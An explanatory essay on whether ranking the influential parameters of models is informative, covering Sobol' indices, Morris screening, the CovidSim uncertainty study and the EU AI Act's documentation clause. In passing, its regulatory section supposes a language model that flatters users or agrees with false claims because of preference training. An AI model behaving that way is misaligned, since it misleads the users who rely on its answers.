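# Whether naming the influential parameters of a large neural network tells anyone anything

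## What a parameter is and how its influence is measured

Banks, public agencies and online platforms use automated systems to score people, sort their applications and choose what they see on screen. Several laws require the makers or operators of such systems to state which parameters matter to the result and how much. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the documentation of some systems to cover "the relevance of the different parameters". This is easy when the system is a formula with five terms. But a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of unnamed numbers that engineers call parameters.

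People who build simulation models of rivers, epidemics or nuclear reactors faced a similar problem decades ago. They use sensitivity analysis to measure how much a model's output depends on each factor that goes into it. Whether ranking a neural network's parameters this way would be informative depends on what "parameter" refers to. It also depends on how influence is defined, because two common measures can rank the same factors in opposite orders.

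### Four things called a parameter

Suppose a lending platform trains a neural network on its old loans to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The income, debts and years in the current job that the applicant enters on a form are inputs, the data the model receives for one run. They differ between applicants, and the applicant knows what each of them means. The network itself consists of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the old loans. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant.

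Before training, the platform's engineers chose how many layers the network has, how large a step training takes each time it adjusts the weights (the learning rate), and which old loans to include. Machine learning researchers call many of these design choices hyperparameters. If the platform then shows the applications to investors with the likeliest repayers at the top, the predicted chance of repayment becomes a ranking criterion, a stated consideration the platform uses to order its content.

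A question about the platform's "main parameters" therefore has four kinds of correct answer. An applicant could act on being told that income counts for more than years in the job, but would have no use for being told that weight 48 in the second layer counts for more than weight 49, even if it were true.

Sensitivity analysis methods work on all four, so they don't settle which one to report. Practitioners call whatever the analyst varies a "factor". Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, count a model's parameters, its starting conditions and choices about its structure among the possible factors. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, connect the field with machine learning and also accept any variable quantity as a factor. Design choices qualify too. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity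 Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, scored hyperparameters by their effect on a network's final error. An analyst can therefore use much the same mathematics to score the influence of an income, a weight or a learning rate, and the scores look alike.

### Inside a neural network

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) trained a network small enough to describe almost completely. It predicts whether a patient has diabetes from eight inputs, including blood glucose, age and body mass index. Each of the ten neurons in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the results, rescales the sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The second layer combines the ten results into one number, and a final function converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. The network therefore has 80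 weights in the first layer and 10 in the second, plus a few dozen trained numbers for shifting and rescaling.

The number that a neuron produces for a particular input is its activation. A neuron in the loan network might have a weight of 0.5 on income and −1 on debt. Without the rescaling, the sum for an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 (in tens of thousands of euros) is 2 − 1, and the activation is 1. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 3, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. A slight change to the debt weight would alter the activation for the first applicant but not for the second, so the influence of a weight depends on whose data the network is processing.

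Language models use a design called the transformer. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes another vector and adds it to the existing one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

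A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is an ordinary small network much like the diabetes one, and it works on each token's stream separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put into words, the update is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

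After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. All the numbers in the stream are activations. The attention and MLP parts contain the weights and use them to compute what to add to the stream.

Because the layers add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can remove one part's output and see what changes. This method, called ablation, sets a part of the network to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that multiplies each part's output by 1 or 0 before adding it to the stream. Multiplying by 0 removes the part's contribution without changing any weights. A researcher can also ablate a single weight by replacing it with zero in the model file.

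Barez and colleagues score the result by the share of performance lost. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the ablation and only 20 after it, the score is 0.75. A low score is harder to interpret. Many behaviours run along several redundant paths, so removing a part that contributes to a behaviour can have little effect on performance because another part compensates.

### Local and global sensitivity

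The oldest measure of influence is the derivative, also called local sensitivity. It is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in one factor, with everything else held still. In the loan neuron, the derivative of the activation with respect to the debt weight is 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. Both values are correct because each is calculated at a different point.

Many analysts take larger steps but still move one factor at a time from a central starting point. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows how little this explores. The possible combinations of three factors can be drawn as a cube. Steps from the centre along one axis at a time reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points lie on a cross inside the ball that just touches the faces. Even the whole ball fills only about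 half of the cube, and with ten factors the corresponding ball fills a quarter of one percent of the space.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors together over their whole ranges and divides the resulting variation in the output among them. The analyst has to supply each factor's range and how likely each value in it is. The platform's records make this fairly easy for an applicant's income, but Razavi and colleagues point out that a neural network's weights have no obvious ranges, because no physical process underlies them. They add that if the network is retrained from a different random start, a completely different group of neurons may do the same job. A global ranking of weights therefore depends on ranges the analyst made up, and it holds for one particular training run.

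### First-order and total indices

The most common global measures split up the variance of the output. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework in 1993, and the measures usually carry his name. Write Y for the output and V(Y) for its variance when every factor varies. Now fix one factor, Xᵢ, at some value and average the output over all the others. The result, E(Y | Xᵢ), is the mean output for that value of Xᵢ. If this mean moves a lot as Xᵢ runs through its range, the factor has a large effect on its own. The first-order index is the variance of that mean as a share of the whole:

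Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, read it as the fraction by which the output's variance would shrink if one could fix Xᵢ. The total index turns the procedure round. Fix all the factors except Xᵢ (written X₋ᵢ), measure the variance that remains when Xᵢ alone moves, and average over the possible values of the others:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

The total index includes the effect of Xᵢ alone plus every interaction it takes part in. An interaction is a joint effect of two or more factors that is not the sum of their separate effects. If there are no interactions, each factor's total index equals its first-order index, and the first-order indices add up to 1. This reading assumes that the factors vary independently, which is a strong assumption for loan applicants, whose incomes and debts tend to be correlated.

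A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the loan score be

f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃

where X₁ is income, X₂ is the movement of interest rates, and X₃ is the applicant's net savings, negative for someone in debt. Rising rates help savers and hurt debtors, hence the product. Let the three be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variance of f is 5. Income contributes 1, and the doubled product 2·X₂·X₃ contributes 4, because X₂·X₃ has mean 0 and variance 1, and doubling it multiplies the variance by four. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

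When income X₁ is fixed, the product averages to zero, so the mean output is X₁. Its variance is 1, and dividing by the total variance of 5 gives a first-order index of 0.2. When the interest rate X₂ is fixed, the mean output is 2·X₂ times the mean of X₃. This is zero at any rate, because savers' gains and debtors' losses cancel. The first-order index of X₂ is therefore 0, and the same argument gives 0 for X₃.

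To calculate the total index of X₂, we fix income and savings instead. The remaining variance is 4·X₃², which averages to 4. Dividing this by the total variance of 5 gives 0.8. The total index of X₃ is also 0.8, and that of income is still 0.2.

| Factor | Derivative at the average applicant | First-order index | Total index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (income) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
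| X₂ (interest rates) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| X₃ (net savings) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A platform that published first-order effects, or derivatives at the average applicant (where all three factors are zero), would name income as the only influential factor and leave out the two that matter most. A knowledgeable reader could still tell that something was missing from the first-order list, because its entries add up to only 0.2 and the other 80 percent must come from interactions. The total indices add up to 1.8 because they count the same interaction twice. The last column avoids this by using Shapley values, which come from game theory. As Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its factors, so they add up to 1. The equal split is a convention, though,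 so it doesn't show that half of the interaction is due to interest rates.

Ablation has the same problem. Setting X₂, X₃ or both to zero reduces f to X₁ and cuts the variance from 5 to 1, a drop of 4. Adding the drops from the two single ablations therefore gives 8, which is more than the total variance.

Researchers use the total index largely to avoid reporting every interaction separately. A model with d factors has 2ᵈ − 1 single and joint effects, or 1,023 for ten factors.

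### What the calculation costs

Nobody can work out these averages by hand for a real model, so the analyst estimates them by running the model many times. The direct method is very wasteful. Razavi and colleagues give an example with ten factors, a thousand values for each factor and a thousand runs for each inner average, which requires ten million runs in total.

The standard remedy is a sampling plan called pick-freeze. The analyst draws two tables of random factor values, A and B, each with N rows and one column per factor. Each row is one complete setting of the model. For each factor, the analyst then copies A and replaces that factor's column with the one from B. The model runs once on every row of every table. With d factors there are d + 2 tables, so the plan takes N(d + 2) runs. For ten factors and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs instead of ten million.

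A row of A and the matching row of the copy differ in only one factor, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of the total index. In the loan example, the difference for X₂ is 2(X₂ − X₂′)·X₃, where X₂′ is the value from B. Its square averages 8, half of that is 4, and 4/5 gives 0.8 again. A row of B and the matching row of the copy share only that one factor, and the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of the first-order index. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) presents replacing awkward variances with easily estimated covariances as the core of the method.

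The number of runs grows with d, the number of factors. With ten thousand factors and N = 1,000, the formula gives about ten million runs. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), who work on neural networks with more than ten thousand factors, call the computation prohibitive for models with many factors. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) describes sampling designs that give all first-order and pairwise indices in 2N runs, however many factors the model has, but the number of runs these designs need for total indices still grows in proportion to the number of factors.

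Analysts with many factors and a slow model therefore often begin with Max Morris's 1991 screening method, which needs fewer runs. The analyst starts at a random point, moves one factor by a fixed step Δ, and records the elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by Δ. The analyst then moves each of the remaining factors in turn, which takes d + 1 runs in all. Repeating this from r random starting points spreads these local steps over the whole range, for a total of r(d + 1) runs.

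Analysts summarize each factor's elementary effects by their average size and their spread. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses these two summaries to sort factors into three groups. Some have negligible effects. Some have large effects that are the same everywhere, which means that the factor acts linearly and alone. The rest have effects that vary from place to place, because the factor acts non-linearly or interacts with others, and the method cannot tell which. In the loan example, the elementary effect of income is always 1, while that of interest rates is 2·X₃, which is positive for savers and negative for debtors. A plain average of the interest rate effects would be near zero and understate the influence of interest rates, as the first-order index does, so analysts average the absolute values.

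Francom and Nachtsheim tested Morris screening on a ten-input model of metal strength. With 44 runs, it ranked input 6 as the most important, followed by inputs 3 and 7. Their reference calculation, with two million runs, ranked the same three highest: input 6 alone explained about 70 percent of the variance, input 3 about 10 percent and input 7 about 5 percent. They also fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to 1,000 runs, and the Sobol' indices they got from it matched the reference. For a building-energy model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts a variance-based analysis at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times the computation of Morris screening. Morris screening can identify which inputs to keep, but it does not give each input's share of the variance.

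These methods work on neural networks as long as there are few factors. Miao and Matveev computed Sobol' indices for the eight inputs of their diabetes network, using samples of up to 65,536 points, and found that glucose, body mass index and age were the most influential. They then retrained the network on only those three inputs and insulin. It was right for about 80 percent of the test patients, close to the 82.5 percent it had reached with all eight inputs, while a network trained on the other four was right for about 69 percent. A doctor can check the ranking against what is known about diabetes.

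For a standard image classifier, the two researchers judged global analysis practically impossible for networks of that size and returned to local sensitivity. Each picture had 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Ranking the weights of a language model with a billion weights means ranking a billion factors. With N = 1,000, pick-freeze would take about a trillion runs of the model, and Morris screening from ten starting points would take about ten billion.

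## CovidSim, a simulation model whose influential parameters could be named

CovidSim is an epidemic simulator with 940 parameters, a tiny number compared with a language model's billions of weights but still far too many to vary together. Even so, researchers named the few that mattered most, and people who had never seen the code could understand the names.

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted CovidSim from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. CovidSim creates an artificial population from data on where people live and simulates how they infect one another in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Users can switch on measures such as school closures or social distancing and compare the predicted deaths. The group's March 2020 results, known as Report 9, helped move the British government from a policy of herd immunity to suppressing the virus.

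Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, measured how much the uncertainty in the model's parameters carries over into its predictions. A modelling group at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, commissioned the work, according to team members Edeling and Crommelin.

### From 940 parameters to 19

The team arrived at 940 by counting every entry in the program's input files. Most of these entries have little to do with the virus. Highfield, in *Coronavirus*, reports Ferguson's estimate that up to 800 of them describe things such as the population, household sizes and hospital demand. Ferguson also estimated that the core of the model has only six or seven parameters when no control measures are in force. Other entries, such as the vaccination parameters, played no role in these simulations.

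Edeling and colleagues picked 60 parameters to examine, with advice from the Imperial group. They gave each a range, based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. They cut the 60 to 19 in three exploratory rounds, then varied those 19 together in a final round.

The sampling method starts with a single value for every input. It uses the runs so far to build a polynomial that approximates the program's output. At each step it tries new values for some inputs, alone or in combination, runs the program with them and compares the results with the polynomial's predictions. It keeps the new values that gave the largest error and repeats. Influential inputs therefore get more and more values, while an input with no effect keeps its single value. A full grid with three values for each of 19 inputs would take over a billion runs (3¹⁹). The adaptive method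 took 3,000 runs per scenario. The team then calculated the Sobol' indices from the polynomial.

Nobody varied the other 880 parameters, so the 19 are the most influential of the 60 that experts thought worth testing. The claim that the untested ones matter less depends on the experts' judgement. The team published the whole list with the Imperial group's reasons for including or excluding parameters, so a reader can dispute an exclusion.

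### Three parameters and half of the variance

The final round covered two scenarios. In both, schools and universities close and social distancing begins when weekly intensive care admissions pass one threshold, and these measures end when admissions fall below a lower one. The stricter scenario has thresholds of 60 and 15 admissions and assumes that each infected person initially infects 2.4 others, a figure called R0. The looser one has thresholds of 400 and 300 and an R0 of 2.6. The output is total deaths over 800 days.

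The same three parameters had the largest first-order indices in both scenarios:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in Report 9 | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Days between catching the virus and becoming infectious | 4.59 | 3 to 6 |
| Relative contact rate under social distancing | Share of ordinary contacts that continue | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Delay to case isolation | Days before a suspected case isolates | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

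Together they explained roughly 50 percent of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67 percent in the looser one. All 19 first-order indices added up to a little under 80 percent and about 90 percent, respectively, and interactions accounted for the remaining 10 to 20 percent or so. The latent period was the most influential parameter only in the first weeks, when a longer latent period slows exponential growth. The ranking of the less influential parameters differed between the scenarios.

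The team also calculated how much the program magnifies uncertainty. They divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, which gave an average of 0.195 for the inputs. For predicted deaths, the figure was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, or 3.1 and 2.0 times the input average. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that CovidSim amplifies uncertainty by 300 percent. The ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares the combined effect of 19 varying inputs with the spread of one average input. A program that simply multiplied nine independent inputs of that spread would have a ratio of about 3.2.

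Even so, the effect on the predictions was large. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean over all the runs was almost double that, and the least likely outcomes were five to six times as high.

### What outsiders could do with the list

A list like this can show researchers which inputs are worth measuring more precisely. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis in Epidemic Modelling using Polynomial Chaos*, a 2021 paper on Danish data, cites the CovidSim indices for this purpose, and Razavi and colleagues include it among the main uses of sensitivity analysis. Doctors can measure the latent period by following people who were exposed to the virus, and a health service can find the delay to isolation in its own records. The indices also help estimate how much such measurements could achieve. Removing all uncertainty about the three parameters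 would halve the variance in the stricter scenario, which would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30 percent.

Outsiders can also dispute a parameter's value. Report 9 assumed that suspected cases isolate after one day. Someone who believes it took three days in practice can tell from the list that the difference matters to the death count. *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (Medical Xpress, 2021) points out that government policy can influence the isolation delay and the effectiveness of social distancing, but not the latent period.

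The team's leader, Peter Coveney, says the analysis was possible only because Ferguson's group had released its code, and that some other models in government briefings were not open. His comments appear in *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, published by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling works.

The list helped much less in explaining why the predictions were wrong. Recorded deaths in Britain were well above most of the simulated ones in the stricter scenario, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. But they had held the starting conditions, R0 and the admission thresholds fixed, so none of these could appear in the ranking. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) includes R0 in its ranking of a COVID-19 simulation's parameters, and R0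 comes first, with more than twice the score of the next parameter. In the same simulation, replacing permanent immunity with immunity that fades after 180 days raised the peak of infections by 22 percent. This replacement changes the model's structure, so it would not appear in a ranking of parameters.

### Five conditions for an informative list

CovidSim's parameters have meanings outside the code. The latent period, for example, is a property of infected people. *Mind the Assumptions* (Borgonovo, 2022) distinguishes models of phenomena, whose equations researchers develop from theoretical principles, from models of data, for which an analyst picks a general formula and fits it. CovidSim is a model of a phenomenon, so its developers knew what each parameter meant before they gave it a value. When parameters had no sensible meaning individually, the researchers varied them together. CovidSim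 stores a separate contact rate for each age group, and varying these rates independently would have produced absurd populations, so the researchers varied a single exponent that makes the whole age pattern steeper or flatter.

Each parameter also needs a range that someone can defend. CovidSim met this condition only partly. Edeling and colleagues admit that they could just as well have chosen a range of 15 percent either side of the default as 20 percent. They report that the seven parameters describing places and contacts had little effect. But those seven were varied by 20 percent either side, while the contact rate under social distancing was varied by 40 percent. If a parameter acts roughly linearly, halving its range cuts its contribution to the variance to a quarter, so the low ranks of those seven may be partly due to their ranges. Because the team published the ranges, an epidemiologist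 can check them against other evidence.

The analyst must be able to run the model enough times. For CovidSim, this required a supercomputer, an adaptive method and experts who had already discarded most of the parameters. Edeling and colleagues state that they could not have applied their method to all 940 parameters.

A short list of influential parameters is informative only if those few account for most of the variance in the model's output. If the variance had been spread evenly over all 940 parameters, each would have explained about a tenth of one percent, and naming the top three would have been uninformative. The adaptive sampling also relies on a few parameters having most of the influence, because it saves simulation runs by neglecting inputs that have little effect.

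Finally, the list has to stay the same when the code is rewritten. A programmer could rename every variable in CovidSim, reorder the input files or translate the program into another language, and the latent period would still be 4.59 days and have the same effect on deaths. Another group's simulator may rank the parameters differently, but it will usually contain many of the same quantities. *Impact of geography on the importance of parameters in infectious disease models* (2023) analyses an epidemic simulator called FACS, whose parameters include a recovery period and the time from infection to hospital. Epidemiologists can therefore compare the two rankings and investigate any differences.

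### Sensitivity auditing

Even a good ranking takes the model as given. Andrea Saltelli and the philosopher of science Silvio Funtowicz (2014) proposed a broader check for models that inform policy, called sensitivity auditing, which has seven rules. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) applies the rules to several cases, including PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds.

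| Rule | What the auditor looks for | Finding for PISA |
|---|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Size or precision that lends a model more authority than its evidence supports | A document released by the European Commission predicted economic growth from higher scores |
| Hunt for assumptions | Premises that the modellers left unstated or forgot | One standard suits every country, whatever its curriculum |
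| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated | Organisers report sampling error but not the effect of excluding some pupils |
| Find sensitive assumptions early | Tests that the modellers ran before critics demanded them | Calls to test the rankings went unanswered |
| Aim for transparency | Code and data that outsiders can examine | Outsiders lack the data to check the scores |
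| Do the right sums | The choice of question, and the people whose concerns it leaves out | The test treats education as a means to economic growth |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | All uncertain factors varied together | No such analysis accompanies the published ranks |

Edeling and colleagues' study of CovidSim belongs in the last row. They could not have answered the questions in the other rows by varying parameters. For example, CovidSim did not explicitly model spread in hospitals and care homes, which turned out to be a significant part of the British epidemic. The ranking concerns deaths, so it has no bearing on how much schooling children lost.

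An audit of this kind produces arguments rather than a score, and two auditors may well disagree about whether a model addresses the right question. Lo Piano and colleagues accept this, and they want citizens, journalists and whistleblowers to take part in the assessment alongside experts.

### Official guidance and common practice

Governments already ask for some of this when models support their decisions. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), its handbook for assessing proposed laws, has a methods chapter with separate entries for simulation models and for uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Its guidance is to quantify significant impacts where possible, with effort in proportion to their importance. In *Sensitivity analysis of models*, the Commission's modelling centre advises officials to run uncertainty and sensitivity analysis together. The Commission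 and SAPEA, a body through which European academies advise on policy, have also recommended the seven auditing rules.

Saltelli and colleagues name two American guidelines that prescribe sensitivity analysis, one from the Office of Management and Budget (2006) and one from the Environmental Protection Agency (2009). Highfield quotes an official of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, who said that when the government bases significant decisions on a model, it should publish the model's outputs, methods and key assumptions together. She was criticizing an October 2020 press conference at which the prime minister cited a projection without this information.

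Published research often falls short of these standards. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 19 fields. Of these, 34 percent varied one factor at a time, and only 41 percent used a global method. The remaining quarter had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Varying one factor at a time is adequate for a linear model, but only 7 percent of the papers clearly used one. Since these were the most cited papers, ordinary practice is probably worse. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (2024), Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues still found local methods dominant in practically all disciplines.

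For CovidSim, a one-at-a-time analysis might have found the same three parameters, because interactions accounted for so little of the variance. But the team could not have known this without varying the parameters together. Interactions that explain little of the variance can also still have large effects when inputs are at their extremes. Borgonovo gives the example of a formula for how many units of a product to order, where interactions explain about 1 percent of the variance. With all three inputs starting at their lowest values, raising demand to its maximum adds 121 units to the order, and raising the set-up cost to its maximum adds 81. Raising both adds 271, about 70 more than the sum of the separate effects.

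Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the simpler method persists. Researchers copy it from influential papers, many lack the statistical training for a global analysis, and a program is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. They also suggest that an honest analysis may show that a policy could bring either large gains or large losses, which the people who commissioned the model may not want to hear.

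## The EU AI Act's demand for "the relevance of the different parameters"

Everyone who analysed CovidSim used "parameters" to mean the entries in its input files. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to document the influence of parameters but does not define the word.

The demand appears in two lists. One, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, sets out what the technical documentation must contain for a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Point 2(b) requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to describe the system's general logic, the key design choices, what it "is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters".

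Annex XI is the corresponding list for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Point 2(b) of its first section repeats the phrase and adds "as applicable". Point 1(d) requires the provider to state "the architecture and number of parameters". "Parameters" can only mean weights there, since a model's size isn't measured by counting its inputs or training settings.

### Weights, inputs or design choices

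Lawyers usually presume that a word keeps its meaning within one legal text, which favours reading "parameters" as weights. Annex XI refers to the number of parameters in a model, and Article 3 defines training data in terms of fitting "learnable parameters", which in a neural network are the weights. But under this reading, the provider of a large network would have to assess billions of numbers, which is impractical even with Morris screening. The reading also doesn't suit every system Annex IV covers, since some follow hand-written rules and have no trained weights.

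For many high-risk systems, it makes more sense to read "parameters" as inputs. An official examining a credit score wants to know whether income counts for more than postcode. But Annex IV has another term for inputs, since point 3 mentions "specifications on input data". A language model also has no fixed list of inputs to compare, because users can type anything.

The surrounding text suggests that "parameters" means design choices. In both annexes, the phrase comes directly after the optimisation target and shares a point with the key design choices. In Annex XI, that point begins with "the design specifications of the model and training process". Article 3 gives this reading some support, because its definition of validation data refers to tuning "non-learnable parameters", or hyperparameters. But the provider already has to describe the key design choices under the same point, so the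 phrase adds something only if "relevance" means how much each choice changed the result.

Article 53 exempts many open-source models from the Annex XI documentation if their developers publish the "parameters, including the weights". This wording implies that weights are only one kind of parameter. The exemption also has the odd effect that a developer who publishes every weight does not have to state the relevance of any of them, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

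### From a footnote to two annexes

The history of the phrase is some evidence that "parameters" means inputs. A European Commission white paper of February 2020 proposed keeping records of how developers program high-risk systems. A footnote gave as examples what the model should optimise for and "which weights are designed to certain parameters at the outset". A weight here is the importance that a designer gives to a parameter before the system runs. This fits a points system in which a bank's staff decide that income counts double, but not a neural network, whose weights come from training.

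The Commission's legislative proposal of April 2021 replaced the assigned weights with "relevance", a word that also covers importance nobody assigned. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Annex XI belongs to that chapter and reuses the wording of Annex IV, so a phrase that probably began as a description of scoring formulas came to apply to language models.

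Commentary on the Act does little to clarify this demand. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) quotes three items from point 2(b) and calls them clear requirements, but leaves out the parameters. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) quotes only the general logic, and classes all of point 2(b) as explanation meant to prove compliance. *AI Cards* (2024) analyses the annex in detail and finds that it describes most items only at a high level.

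*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reads the draft annex as requiring global explanations, which cover the whole system, rather than local explanations of single outputs. On that reading, a provider could not answer with the derivatives for one loan applicant. Global sensitivity indices for the inputs would be suitable, although nothing in the text requires them.

The most specific guidance comes from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), in a non-binding guide to technical documentation. It advises providers to cover "all the parameters of the system" and to describe each one's importance and its relationship to the optimisation objective. The guide's example uses "parameters" to mean inputs, although for a neural network the word could also mean every weight. In that example, the provider of a recurrent neural network that controls an insulin pump reports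 that blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar were the most significant parameters, and that it left out blood oxygen because it is difficult to measure accurately.

A doctor could understand this answer and dispute the omission of blood oxygen. But it contains less information than the CovidSim ranking, because it gives no figures, doesn't rank the three inputs, and leaves out the fourth for a reason that concerns measurement rather than influence. AESIA also uses "performance parameters" for what the English text of the Act calls performance metrics, which gives "parameter" another meaning.

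A provider who adopted the Spanish reading could use standard tools for scoring inputs. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) reviews several of them. Two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, explain single outputs, and their scores depend on assumptions such as whether the inputs are independent and which cases serve as the comparison. Other tools plot the average effect of an input over a whole dataset but can miss interactions between inputs. Two providers could therefore publish different rankings for the same system without either making a mistake.

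Technical standards could settle both the meaning and the method. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU commissions and publishes for this purpose, is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

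### The Code of Practice and its 400 words

For general-purpose models, the Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and which came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool and lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency rules.

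The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by a group that Oliver and Bommasani led, contains a Model Documentation Form that companies can fill in to meet the requirements of Annex XI. The form places "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable" under the design specifications, in a section on the training process. In practice, this placement favours reading "parameters" as design choices. The recommended length is 400 words, which also have to cover the stages of training, the methods, the assumptions and the optimisation target.

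Elsewhere in the same form, "parameters" means weights. Companies enter the total number, and the example is 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion. Nobody could describe the relevance of 73 billion weights in 400 words, so the drafters can hardly have meant weights in the entry about relevance.

The form includes a sample answer of about 70 words. It describes a model that starts with random weights and learns in two steps, using Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which it goes through once. It then goes through a dataset of human preferences ten times to make its answers more useful and better aligned with human values.

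The sample does not rank any parameter under any reading. An official would learn that training made ten passes through the preference data, but not whether five would have made a difference. The random starting weights are also the opposite of what the white paper described, because no designer gave any parameter its importance "at the outset".

Different readers may see different parts of the form:

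| Item in the form | Expected answer | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of parameters | One figure | Yes | No | No |
| Approximate number of parameters | One of eight ranges | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process, including the relevance of parameters | About 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the key training choices | About 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |

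The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sees the items intended for it only if it requests them. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities submit their requests through the AI Office. The office and the national authorities must keep the answers confidential. Companies must complete the documentation before they release a model and keep each version for ten years after the release. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information, but does not commit them to it.

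Annex IV requires a company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's language model to document the relevance of the different parameters, but the company does not automatically receive the model developer's answer to the same question. Under the code, it can request additional information that it needs to comply with the Act, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days.

The documentation of a high-risk system is not public. National authorities and the bodies that certify products may inspect it, and the provider must keep it for ten years. A rejected loan applicant cannot demand to see it, although other provisions give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

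### What a regulator can do with the clause

The clause is useful mainly because it gives officials grounds to ask questions. If the AI Office suspects that a model flatters its users because of how its developer trained it on human preferences, officials can request the developer's 400-word answer and then ask what happened when the developer used less of that data. Signatories have committed to supplying additional information where the AI Office needs it for its tasks. The developer must write the first answer before release and keep it, so officials can also compare it with what they find later. Under Article 101 of the Act, a false or incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

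The vague wording helps here because officials could ask for a description of a model's internal parts without waiting for a new law, if researchers find a reliable way to produce one. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter allows for this, since signatories recognise that they may have to take technological developments into account when they provide information.

The objection is that a company can satisfy the clause with an uninformative answer. It could write a paragraph much like the sample, or argue that the phrase is not "applicable" to its model. An official who found the answer inadequate would have no standard to cite. The answers are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check how companies have interpreted the clause, and researchers cannot compare or criticize the answers.

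A developer can give a better answer if "parameters" means design choices. It could train smaller versions of a model with different settings and report how much each setting changed the results, much as Novello and colleagues did. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, and each additional setting requires more training runs. Still, an official could use a statement that, for example, doubling the preference data made the model agree with false claims more often. The form doesn't discourage such an answer, but a company that copies the sample's style will not give one. The 200 words on why the developer made its choices may well be more useful to an official than the 400 that include the clause.

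### The position in December 2026

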